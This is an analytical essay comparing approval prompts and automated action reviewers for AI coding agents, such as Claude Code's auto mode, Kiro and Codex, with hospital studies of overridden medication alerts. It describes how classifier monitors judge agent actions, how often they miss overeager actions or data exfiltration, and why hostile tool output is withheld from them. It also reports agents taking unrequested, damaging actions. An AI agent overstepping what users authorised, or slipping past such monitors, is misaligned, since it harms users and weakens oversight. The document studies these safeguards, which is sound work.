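Supporters of tuning reply that a warning also loses its effect when nobody adjusts it, because users find ways to switch it off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. It concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Because the sample includes only reported problems, it cannot show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

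On this view, critics make an unfair comparison when they set an adaptive warning against one that everybody sees. The fair comparison is with a warning that people evade:

share of dangerous actions stopped = share that still set off a warning × catch rate

If users bypass all prompts in a quarter of sessions and catch dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6% in the rest, the prompts stop about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 13.6%). An adaptive prompt that nobody bypassed would stop as many if it appeared for 75% of dangerous commands. If users also stayed as alert as the testers were early in a session, and caught 17% of the dangerous commands they were prompted about, it would need to appear for only 60%.

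The example assumes that dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions. In practice, people may bypass prompts mainly where an agent can do little damage. Several people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention when the agent worked inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. If so, the ordinary prompts would cover more than 75% of the serious danger, and an adaptive prompt would have to do better to match them.

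Claude Code is also an awkward example for supporters, because its prompts already adapted. Users could click "don't ask again", yet many still turned the prompts off altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, but this figure combines evasion of the warning with the adaptation that supporters recommend. More people might have bypassed the prompts if they could not add exceptions, but we can't tell from these figures. For a fair comparison, a designer would need to know how many dangerous commands still set off a prompt after the system has adapted, and they can't work that out from users' responses alone.

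## The case for keeping users' approvals out of the rules

Some designers look for that missing evidence outside users' responses. In this third approach, the software evaluates each new action based on what the action would do and what the user asked for, regardless of how often people have approved similar actions.

Supporters argue that clicking "approve" is weak evidence that a user accepts the consequences, because the prompt often doesn't show them. In 31 of the 290 problem reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval prompts displayed commands, and users had to guess the effects on their files.

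The user's request helps fill the gap. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what an agent must not do, so the agent has to infer the limits. The agent can finish the task and still cause damage through steps the user never authorized. A reviewer that knows the task can look for those steps.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command and records its effects before deciding whether to allow it. An AI model receives the user's task, the session history, the command and the record of effects. It checks several things separately, including whether the command touched passwords, weakened a security control or set something up to run later. If the model allows the command, the system keeps the result. If it blocks the command, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer alternative.

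### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode judges most actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes up to three checks:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules and allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files.
2. It allows the agent to edit files inside the project folder, because the developer can review those edits in version control, the software that records every change to the code.
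3. It sends almost everything else to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block the action. This includes most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is told to block when in doubt and gives a one-word answer. An action that passes goes ahead at once. If the first answer is to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

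That material consists mainly of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other actions it has taken or proposed. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes tool output, which might contain hostile text. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the tool output, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wants. When it was given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

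Anthropic's documentation sets out the order in which the classifier applies its rules:

- Hard blocks come first, and no request from the user can lift them. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
- Soft blocks cover other risky actions, such as releasing software to customers or running code straight from the internet.
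- Listed exceptions can lift a soft block.
- An explicit request from the user can lift it too.

The request has to be specific. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. According to Anthropic, permission given in conversation covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier also blocks pushes that the default rules would allow. It gets this instruction by rereading the conversation at every check, so the instruction can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message.

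When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users can't change either limit.

Auto mode keeps some of a user's past approvals. It suspends very broad saved rules, such as those for every shell command or any `python` command, and restores them when the user switches to another mode. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force and usually apply before the command reaches the classifier. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let a destructive command through if the danger lies in a part of the command that the rule wasn't written to handle. Users can avoid this by turning on a setting that suspends all their saved allow-rules for shell commands while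 auto mode is active.

### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments and warned that it might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or the classifier lacked context.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had already chosen a different default could keep it. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, and Anthropic planned to change their default later.

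On 22 October Anthropic said that from the following week auto mode would be the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) found on 12 November that interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Manual mode was still the default for unattended command-line runs and for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law.

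### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
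| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also raises the number of overeager actions let through from about 7 to 17 per 100. Anthropic accepts some wrongful blocks because the agent can usually just retry and find another way to do the task.

The 17% is uncertain. It is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30% even if the 52 actions were a random sample. They were not, because the set could not include an overeager action that an employee approved by mistake and nobody flagged later. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these same 52 actions, so that stage's 6.6% may be too favourable.

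### Earlier approvals mistaken for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a force push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier applied that approval to the new one.

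This error, which the third view is meant to prevent, came back through the conversation even though nobody had saved a rule. To know what the user wants, the classifier has to read the conversation, which also contains remarks and approvals that look like permission. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

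Another guard model made a similar mistake. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a request to make an employee an administrator, based on the employee's own claim that a data-protection officer had approved it. The correct response was to ask a human, but the guard assigned a probability of 89% to acting without asking.

Consent is especially hard to judge when requests are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that in this test the classifier missed as many as 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and that 36.8% of actions fell outside its scope. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous cases on purpose, so the 81% doesn't show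 how often the classifier misses such actions in everyday use. It does suggest that the 17% depends heavily on how clearly users say what they want.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage as serious as deleting rows from a live company database.

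Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the result could reverse across all sessions if the safety systems flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm would then make up a slightly larger share of all sessions in auto mode (0.072%) than in manual mode (0.063%). Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

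Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they gave the agent. A model graded the harm, and the company that sells the product published the result. The comparison is consistent with the experiment on paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but neither result shows that auto mode is safer than careful review. Anthropic still advises people to check the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems.

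### Automated approval in Kiro and Codex

Other companies have built similar reviewers. Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, introduced one on 10 November 2026, which Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, describe. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gained its Auto-review in April. The three systems differ in which actions they review and in what happens when the reviewer keeps refusing:

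| | Claude Code auto mode | Kiro "Approve for me" | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading, project edits and those settled by a saved rule | Actions that no user rule covers | Actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly to leave the sandbox |
| Possible decisions | Allow or block | Allow, block or ask the user | Allow or deny |
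| After repeated blocks | Prompts the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Prompts the user after 3 steps in a row with a block | Stops the agent's current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Kiro's feature is off by default. In one week of use inside Amazon, saved rules settled about 70% of actions and an Anthropic model reviewed the rest. For every 1,000 actions, there were about 300 reviews, of which about six led to a question for the user and fewer than three to a block. Giri and Raina don't report how many dangerous actions the model let through. When Kiro goes back to asking the user, the prompt includes an option to create a lasting "allow" rule, so users' approvals can still change what the model reviews later.

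Codex relies more on its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280, and the automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

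The Codex reviewer also gets more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, and can run its own read-only checks. In OpenAI's tests it refused 90.3% of overeager actions, a larger share than Claude Code's classifier caught. But OpenAI invented its test cases, while Anthropic collected real ones, so the results don't show which system is safer.

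Codex's treatment of overrides comes closest to the third view. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action, but the approval doesn't extend to similar actions. The reviewer checks the retry again, with a note that the user has approved it, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

### What a central reviewer doesn't know

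A reviewer that applies the same standard rules to everyone lacks much of the information the user has. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the project folder and the online repositories already linked to it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* notes that the classifier may therefore block routine work, such as saving files to a company's own cloud storage. The employee knows that the storage belongs to the company, but someone has to add it to the settings before the classifier will treat it as trusted.

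Some of this knowledge can come from the situation itself, without any record of past clicks. For example, before a command that would discard any unsaved changes to a project, Anthropic's Claude Code checks whether such changes exist and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives the project's written instructions.

Other local knowledge comes from users' habits. After auto mode blocks several actions, Claude Code can offer to "teach" it about the user's environment. If the user agrees, Claude Code drafts a description of what to trust. Anthropic says the draft is based on the project's files, the user's saved allow-rules, and the web hosts, storage locations and command names in recent commands. The user then accepts or rejects the whole draft.

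This lets past behaviour influence the rules again. A storage location may appear in the draft because the agent has used it often, but frequent use doesn't show that it is safe for private data. The damage is limited, since trusting a location lets the agent send data there but not delete things. The user also sees the draft before it takes effect, but someone tired of blocks has a good reason to accept it without reading every line.

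### Whether users lose a say

Automatic review also takes decisions away from users, and some would rather make them themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three ways of involving people in these decisions. 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond them. One group decided whether to approve each action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

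| Who decided | Share of the seven unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% |
| The model, with doubtful cases left to the participant | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected, although only their difference from the first group was statistically reliable. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

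The study's model reviewed each action against the task. It referred all seven unrequested actions to the participant, along with three of the eleven that the tasks required. If the software had blocked all ten, as a strict version of the third view might suggest, it would have stopped the three required actions as well as the unrequested ones, at least until the user stepped in.

However, people sometimes welcome actions they didn't request. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 37 of the 44 people in the second group approved it. Some may have approved carelessly, since nothing was at stake in an imaginary day, but others may have wanted the call. Blocking every unrequested action would take that choice away. The case for blocking is stronger for actions that are hard to undo, such as permanently deleting a document, which 16 of the 44 approved.

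### Developers tune the reviewer too

Even when users' approvals are kept out of the rules, users' impatience with interruptions still affects a system's design, because its developers want people to use it. OpenAI says it accepted somewhat more missed problems from its code-review agent, a separate tool from Auto-review, in exchange for fewer false alarms, so that people wouldn't bypass it. The second stage of Claude Code's classifier involves a similar tradeoff.

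The people who adjust these systems also see users' reactions. Anthropic asks users to report wrongful blocks through a feedback command. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI monitors how often users override Auto-review and which commands it frequently flags. In March, Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode blocked included pushing code directly to a project's main branch. By November, auto mode allowed these pushes by default but still checked their contents. Complaints may have contributed to the change, but Anthropic may also have concluded that the risk was low, since a project can have its own protections for the main branch.

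OpenAI's measure of usability uses approvals more directly. Trębacz and colleagues took requests that users had approved and scored the reviewer higher when it approved them too. This is a reasonable way to find needless refusals, but if a tired user had approved something dangerous, a correct refusal would have lowered the reviewer's score. OpenAI used separate tests for safety, which limits the problem as long as it gives those tests enough weight.

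The loop can therefore move from the user to the developer, where it changes the rules for everyone. The feedback is still lopsided, because wrongful blocks draw more complaints than wrongful approvals, but developers can look for the missing evidence in ways a single user can't. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test auto mode with artificial dangerous actions, and then adjusted the classifier. Apollo tested the adjusted classifier on cases Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the cases the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

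## Does an override show that the warning was wrong?

Someone who overrides a warning may have recognised a false alarm, accepted a real risk for a good reason, or missed a real danger. All three look the same in the log, so researchers have to check overrides against other evidence. The most thorough check is possible in hospitals, where a reviewer can read the patient's record afterwards and judge whether the clinician had good grounds to override the warning.

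### Overrides checked against patients' records

In this kind of study, called a chart review, a panel first writes criteria for when overriding each type of alert is appropriate. For example, overriding an allergy alert might be appropriate if the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction. Two reviewers then separately apply the criteria to each override, and a third person settles any disagreement.

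Reviewers at Brigham and Women's Hospital studied overrides of medication alerts in six intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017. Clinicians there overrode 88.5% of alerts about doses, allergies, drug interactions, kidney function and drugs unsuitable for older patients. The reviewers judged 81.6% of the 2,448 overrides they examined to be appropriate. They also searched the records for adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) of the kind each alert had warned about. Where the patient had received the drug, they found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

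The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness, which suggests that the reviewers' judgments reflected real danger. However, the reviewers were certain that the drug caused the event in only 4 of the 56 cases. In 36, the event was a lengthened interval in the heart's electrical cycle, which raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but may cause no symptoms. One patient had a cardiac arrest and later died, after a clinician overrode an alert about adding the antidepressant trazodone to an HIV drug. The reviewers considered the combination a possible cause.

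Appropriate overrides were not always safe either. Going by the two rates above, they preceded about three quarters of the 56 events, because clinicians made many more appropriate overrides than inappropriate ones.

In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and colleagues (2020) reviewed a year of alerts about dangerous drug combinations at a hospital with a new prescribing system. The hospital had previously designated the most dangerous combinations as "hard stops", alerts that clinicians cannot override. The new system let clinicians override these alerts, and they did so 193 times (87.3%). The reviewers judged only one of those overrides (0.5%) appropriate. Clinicians overrode 95.8% of the other interaction alerts, and in a sample of 371 of those overrides, the reviewers judged 68.7% appropriate.

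The study's overall figure of 45.4% appropriate overrides is misleadingly low, because the reviewers looked at every override of the most serious alerts but only a small sample of the rest. If each group were weighted by its actual size, about 68% of all the overrides would be appropriate. The 192 inappropriate overrides of the most serious alerts would then have almost no effect on the average.

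Edrees and colleagues also found that, among patients who received the drugs, an adverse event followed 9.4% of the inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of the appropriate ones. A clinician who overrides a warning inappropriately will therefore usually see no harm, and so has little chance to learn from the mistake.

A three-year study at a 793-bed teaching hospital found that the type of alert made an even larger difference. Reviewers judged about 60% of all overrides appropriate. The share was 98% for alerts about duplicate drugs and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but 26.4% for alerts that suggested another drug because of the patient's age and 2.2% for those that did so because of kidney function.

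### Similar override rates, opposite verdicts

If override rates were a good guide to which warnings are wrong, reviewers should reach similar verdicts on alerts with similar rates. The table compares the results of Edrees and colleagues with those of two hospital studies listed in the review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

| Alerts | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
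|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous drug combinations (Edrees and colleagues) | 87.3% | 0.5% |
| Other high-priority combinations (Edrees and colleagues) | 95.8% | 68.7% |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78.0% | 12% |
| Drug allergy, same outpatients | 77.4% | 92% |
| Dose, intensive care | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Kidney function, same intensive care units | 97.1% | 87.5% |

The outpatient kidney and allergy alerts had override rates less than one percentage point apart. Reviewers found that clinicians were wrong to override the kidney alerts in 88% of cases and right to override the allergy alerts in 92%. A hospital that hid every alert with an override rate above 75% would hide both. It would also hide the alerts about the most dangerous drug combinations, unless someone had set those to always appear.

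Kidney alerts appear near both ends of the range, so a category's name is not a reliable guide either. The intensive care units had recently switched to a commercial system, in which about half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium. Their old system had not shown those alerts, and many of the new ones were clinically unimportant.

Even when clinicians rarely override an alert, most of their overrides may be inappropriate. Clinicians in the same intensive care units overrode 2.3% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers judged 14.3% of those overrides appropriate. In a study of an alert system called MedGuard, physicians overrode 38.7% of alerts, and 2.2% of the overrides were appropriate. If a warning is nearly always right, most overrides of it are likely to be mistakes.

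At the other extreme, one hospital's clinicians overrode all 42,195 kidney alerts that appeared in a year. Reviewers checked 300 alerts of each of two types:

| Alert | Overridden | Alerts judged appropriate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the dose | 100% | 12.5% | 90.5% |
| Avoid the drug | 100% | 29.6% | 76.5% |

When people override every alert, the share of overrides that are appropriate depends almost entirely on how often the alerts are wrong. Here 87.5% of the dose alerts were wrong and 90.5% of the overrides were appropriate. An override doesn't show that an alert was wrong, because clinicians would have overridden a correct alert too. They overrode 100% of the alerts, and if the two samples are typical, that included inappropriately overriding about 3,500 dose alerts and 1,200 "avoid" alerts.

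A clinician's override rate is also a poor sign of expertise. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that the 25 people who overrode kidney alerts most often, at a rate of 95%, were right slightly less often than everyone else.

### What counts as appropriate

These verdicts depend on the reviewers' criteria, and studies of similar alerts can reach very different results. The review lists two studies of drug interaction alerts that covered the same three years and included outpatients. Clinicians overrode about 60% of the alerts in both, but reviewers judged 12% of the overrides appropriate in one study and 68.2% in the other.

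The study with the higher figure, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides in primary care. Clinicians' most common reason, chosen in 43.9% of cases, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. A panel that accepts this promise will approve far more overrides than one that checks the record to see whether the monitoring was done.

Some criteria leave almost no room for an appropriate override. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, which studied clinicians who chose the reason "Inaccurate warning", classed an interaction override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk of the harm in question, however rare, so none of the 15 interaction overrides was judged appropriate. The doctors may have known about the risk and thought it acceptable in an intensive care unit, where staff watch patients closely.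 If so, they were wrong to call the alert inaccurate, but not necessarily wrong to prescribe the drugs. A similar standard may partly explain the 0.5% that Edrees and colleagues found.

Reviewers who share written criteria usually agree with one another. Researchers measure this with kappa, which is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

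In the studies covered by the review, reviewers' agreement on override verdicts was high, with kappa ranging from 0.79 to 0.97. This means that the reviewers understood the criteria in the same way, but they could agree this closely even if the criteria were wrong.

### What the log leaves out

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, which judged only 7.3% of alerts clinically appropriate, was conducted in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. It also checked how well the software's log reflected what physicians had done. The alerts appeared as text beside the order and required no answer. The log counted an alert as overridden if the physician left the order unchanged.

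The researchers took 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as heeded. Reviewers judged 7% of the overridden alerts appropriate, compared with 7.7% of the heeded ones. If physicians mostly heeded appropriate alerts and overrode inappropriate ones, the difference should have been much larger.

The researchers found part of the explanation for this result in the patients' records. Many physicians had deleted an order after the alert and then entered it again within 48 hours. Reclassifying these cases as overrides raised the number of overrides in the sample from 200 to 355, so about 155 of the 182 alerts originally counted as heeded had actually been overridden.

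With the corrected labels, physicians' decisions look much more informative:

| Physician's real response | Alerts | Alerts judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the alert | 355 | 15 (4%) |
| Heeded the alert | 27 | 13 (48%) |

A suppression model trained on the original log would have learned from labels that were mostly wrong in one of the two groups. The corrected record would have given it more useful labels, but many would still have been wrong, since physicians overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that reviewers thought were right.

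These numbers don't represent the whole system, because the researchers deliberately chose 20 alerts that physicians often overrode. They also counted an alert as appropriate only if it suited the patient and had actually helped the physician, so the verdict depended partly on the physician's response. Agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.47 for the verdicts on alerts and 0.28 for the verdicts on responses. The 0.28 exaggerates the disagreement, because reviewers who approve more than 90% of responses will often agree by chance, but it is still far below what most chart reviews report.

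A physician may override an alert and still act on it later, so an alert logged as overridden may have worked. In the survey for *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, 88.4% of respondents rated the alerts moderately to very useful, although physicians overrode most of them.

### Approval rates for AI agents

Companies' figures for AI agents are mostly approval rates, without a review of whether each approval was right. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. Giri and Raina report that users of Kiro's command-line version approved 97.1% of requests in a sample week. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of the agent's actions, so users refused roughly 5 of every 1,000 actions.

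Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the rate alone can't show this. If 1 prompt in 100 concerned a dangerous command, a perfectly careful user who refused only those commands would approve 99% of prompts, and a user who never read the prompts would approve 100%. Real users approve fewer than either, presumably because they also refuse harmless actions that they don't want.

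The rate also leaves out everyone who has turned the prompts off. In the Kiro sample, 13.4% of sessions started with a setting that lets the agent use every tool without asking. If the most impatient users choose this setting, the remaining approvals come from more careful users. If experienced users choose it because they know when the agent is safe, the bias could be in the opposite direction.

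Before starting a large task, Claude Code can present a plan and ask the user to approve it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission requests, so they don't automatically approve whatever the agent shows them.

It is harder to tell from this whether users read permission prompts carelessly. A plan gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does. They may reject a harmless plan because it leaves out a step or uses the wrong library, and Anthropic doesn't report their reasons. Plans may also need changing far more often than commands need stopping. To compare how carefully people read the two, a researcher would need to know how many of each should have been rejected.

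### The planted dangerous command

In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The right answer to that prompt was to refuse, so approving it was a mistake and did not show that the warning was wrong. The testers, hired through a research vendor, knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The experiment changed only the text of the prompt, so an approval never ran anything harmful.

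The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 of these commands and the testers alone stopped 6. The other numbers in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
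| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Simon Willison pointed out on his weblog that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous actions. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Having a tester check every command the classifier allowed would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. The 5% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 6 cases, but the testers don't seem to have made up for the classifier's misses.

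The testers' refusals fell from about 17% to about 5% as sessions got longer, while the classifier's rate did not change. The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people approve requests with less scrutiny because there are so many. It may also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who approved most quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the planted command appeared, or how many testers were in each group.

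Developers with their own files at stake might refuse more than the testers did, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Other features of the experiment also limit how far it applies to ordinary use:

- The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.
- It isn't clear how much the testers knew about software. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while a caption that Willison quotes calls them developers.
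- The commands were clearly dangerous. A command that looks ordinary but does harm would probably be harder to catch, for people and perhaps for the classifier.

The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers stop dangerous commands in their own work. But the experiment does show that hundreds of people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it appears in a series of harmless ones.

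### How much evidence an approval provides

An approval is evidence that an action is harmless only if people approve harmless actions more often than dangerous ones. The strength of that evidence is a ratio:

strength = share of harmless actions approved / share of dangerous actions approved

A ratio of 1 means that the approval provides no evidence. If users approve 97% of harmless actions and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones, the ratio is 1.12. After 50 prompts, when testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands, it falls to 1.02. These ratios are only rough estimates, because the calculation combines data from real users and paid testers and assumes that nearly all real prompts are harmless.

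If people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones, they are 1.12 times as likely to approve a harmless command as a dangerous one. If 1 command in 100 is dangerous, an approval therefore lowers the chance that the command is dangerous from 1% to only about 0.9%, while a refusal raises it to about 4.4%. Refusals are better evidence for tightening a system's rules than approvals are for loosening them, although refusals are much rarer.

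In the corrected Seoul data, physicians overrode 340 of 354 wrong alerts (96%) and 15 of 28 correct ones (54%). The same calculation gives these overrides a strength of 1.8. The physicians' overrides were better evidence than the testers' approvals, as one would expect, since the physicians knew their patients and were responsible for them.

A program that gives repeated approvals equal weight will overestimate how strongly they show that an action is harmless. Twenty approvals with a strength of 1.12 would together raise the odds that the action is harmless about tenfold if each came from a new, independent look. But a user who approves the same command twenty times in an afternoon has probably looked at it properly only once or twice, and the later approvals mostly repeat the first decision.

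### What to record with an override

An override shows that the user chose to go ahead at that moment. If the only question is what the user prefers, as with sharing a calendar, that may be enough. A high override rate also shows that a warning rarely changes what people do, provided the log records repeated orders and later precautions. That is a good reason for a hospital to investigate the warning, but it isn't enough to decide between removing and redesigning it, because an alert that everyone ignores may still be right.

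A system needs data on what happened after an override to determine whether the danger was real. In a hospital, the data should show whether the physician entered the same order again, whether the patient received the drug, and whether staff did the monitoring they promised. For an AI agent, they should show what the command changed and whether the user later had to undo it. A single outcome is weak evidence because most bad overrides cause no visible harm, so the system needs many.

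Users' stated reasons are helpful if someone checks a sample of them against the records for each type of alert. Only 22 of 493 clinicians in the intensive care study ever chose "Inaccurate warning", so a system that adapts only to this reason would get feedback from very few people. According to *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, colleagues often can't see the reason, but they should be able to, especially when the user leaves the matter to one of them.

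How the user reviewed the action before clicking also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking how long people spend on each review. They may be paying less attention if that time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or if the time doesn't rise when the agent's actions become more complex. The paper also recommends planting known errors in the agent's output, as Anthropic did with its testers. This is the most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch, because the designer knows in advance which answers are right.

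Without a planted error, quick approvals are ambiguous. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study that a user who rarely interacts with an agent may be paying little attention or may have described the task well at the start. A user who writes to the agent often may only be sending automatic requests for corrections. The team therefore combined several measures in its main experiment, including task results, what participants did and looked at, physiological signals and self-reports.

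*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, gives little reason to put more trust in approvals from people who worry about risk or work in dangerous fields. More than 60% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but the more concerned developers were not consistently more careful about what they approved. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of seven types of action. The answers were self-reported, and developers in dangerous fields may simply have been more honest or more aware of what they skipped.

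People also disagree about which actions were dangerous. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by AI agents as risky or not, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52, well below the level in most hospital chart reviews. The paper concludes that there is no single correct safety label for such actions. If a record keeps each reviewer's label instead of only the majority's, a designer can tell whether a user approved an action that everyone considers dangerous or one that careful people would disagree about.

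## Do fewer warnings make people read the ones that remain?

If people override warnings partly because they have stopped reading them, tuning protects them better only if their attention returns once the useless warnings have gone. Whether it does depends on why it faded. Researchers offer three explanations, and each predicts a different remedy:

- People get too many warnings. Each one uses up a little time and attention, so removing any of them should help, even correct ones.
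- Too few of the warnings are true. People have learned that a warning is usually false and respond accordingly. Removing false warnings should help, but removing true and false ones in equal proportion should not.
- People have seen the same warning too often. This is habituation, a weakening response to a repeated warning. A break or a change in the warning's appearance should help.

In everyday use, the three causes tend to occur together. When a hospital adds bad alerts, staff see more alerts, a smaller share of them are true, and more of them are repeats. Any of the three could have caused the fall in refusals during long sessions among Anthropic's paid testers.

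### Reminders in primary care

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the causes using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The team couldn't check by hand which were useful, so it counted repeats as a stand-in for useless ones. A repeat was a reminder or alert that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

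| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Share of repeats 5 percentage points higher | 10% lower |
| 100 more patient visits per year | No reliable difference |

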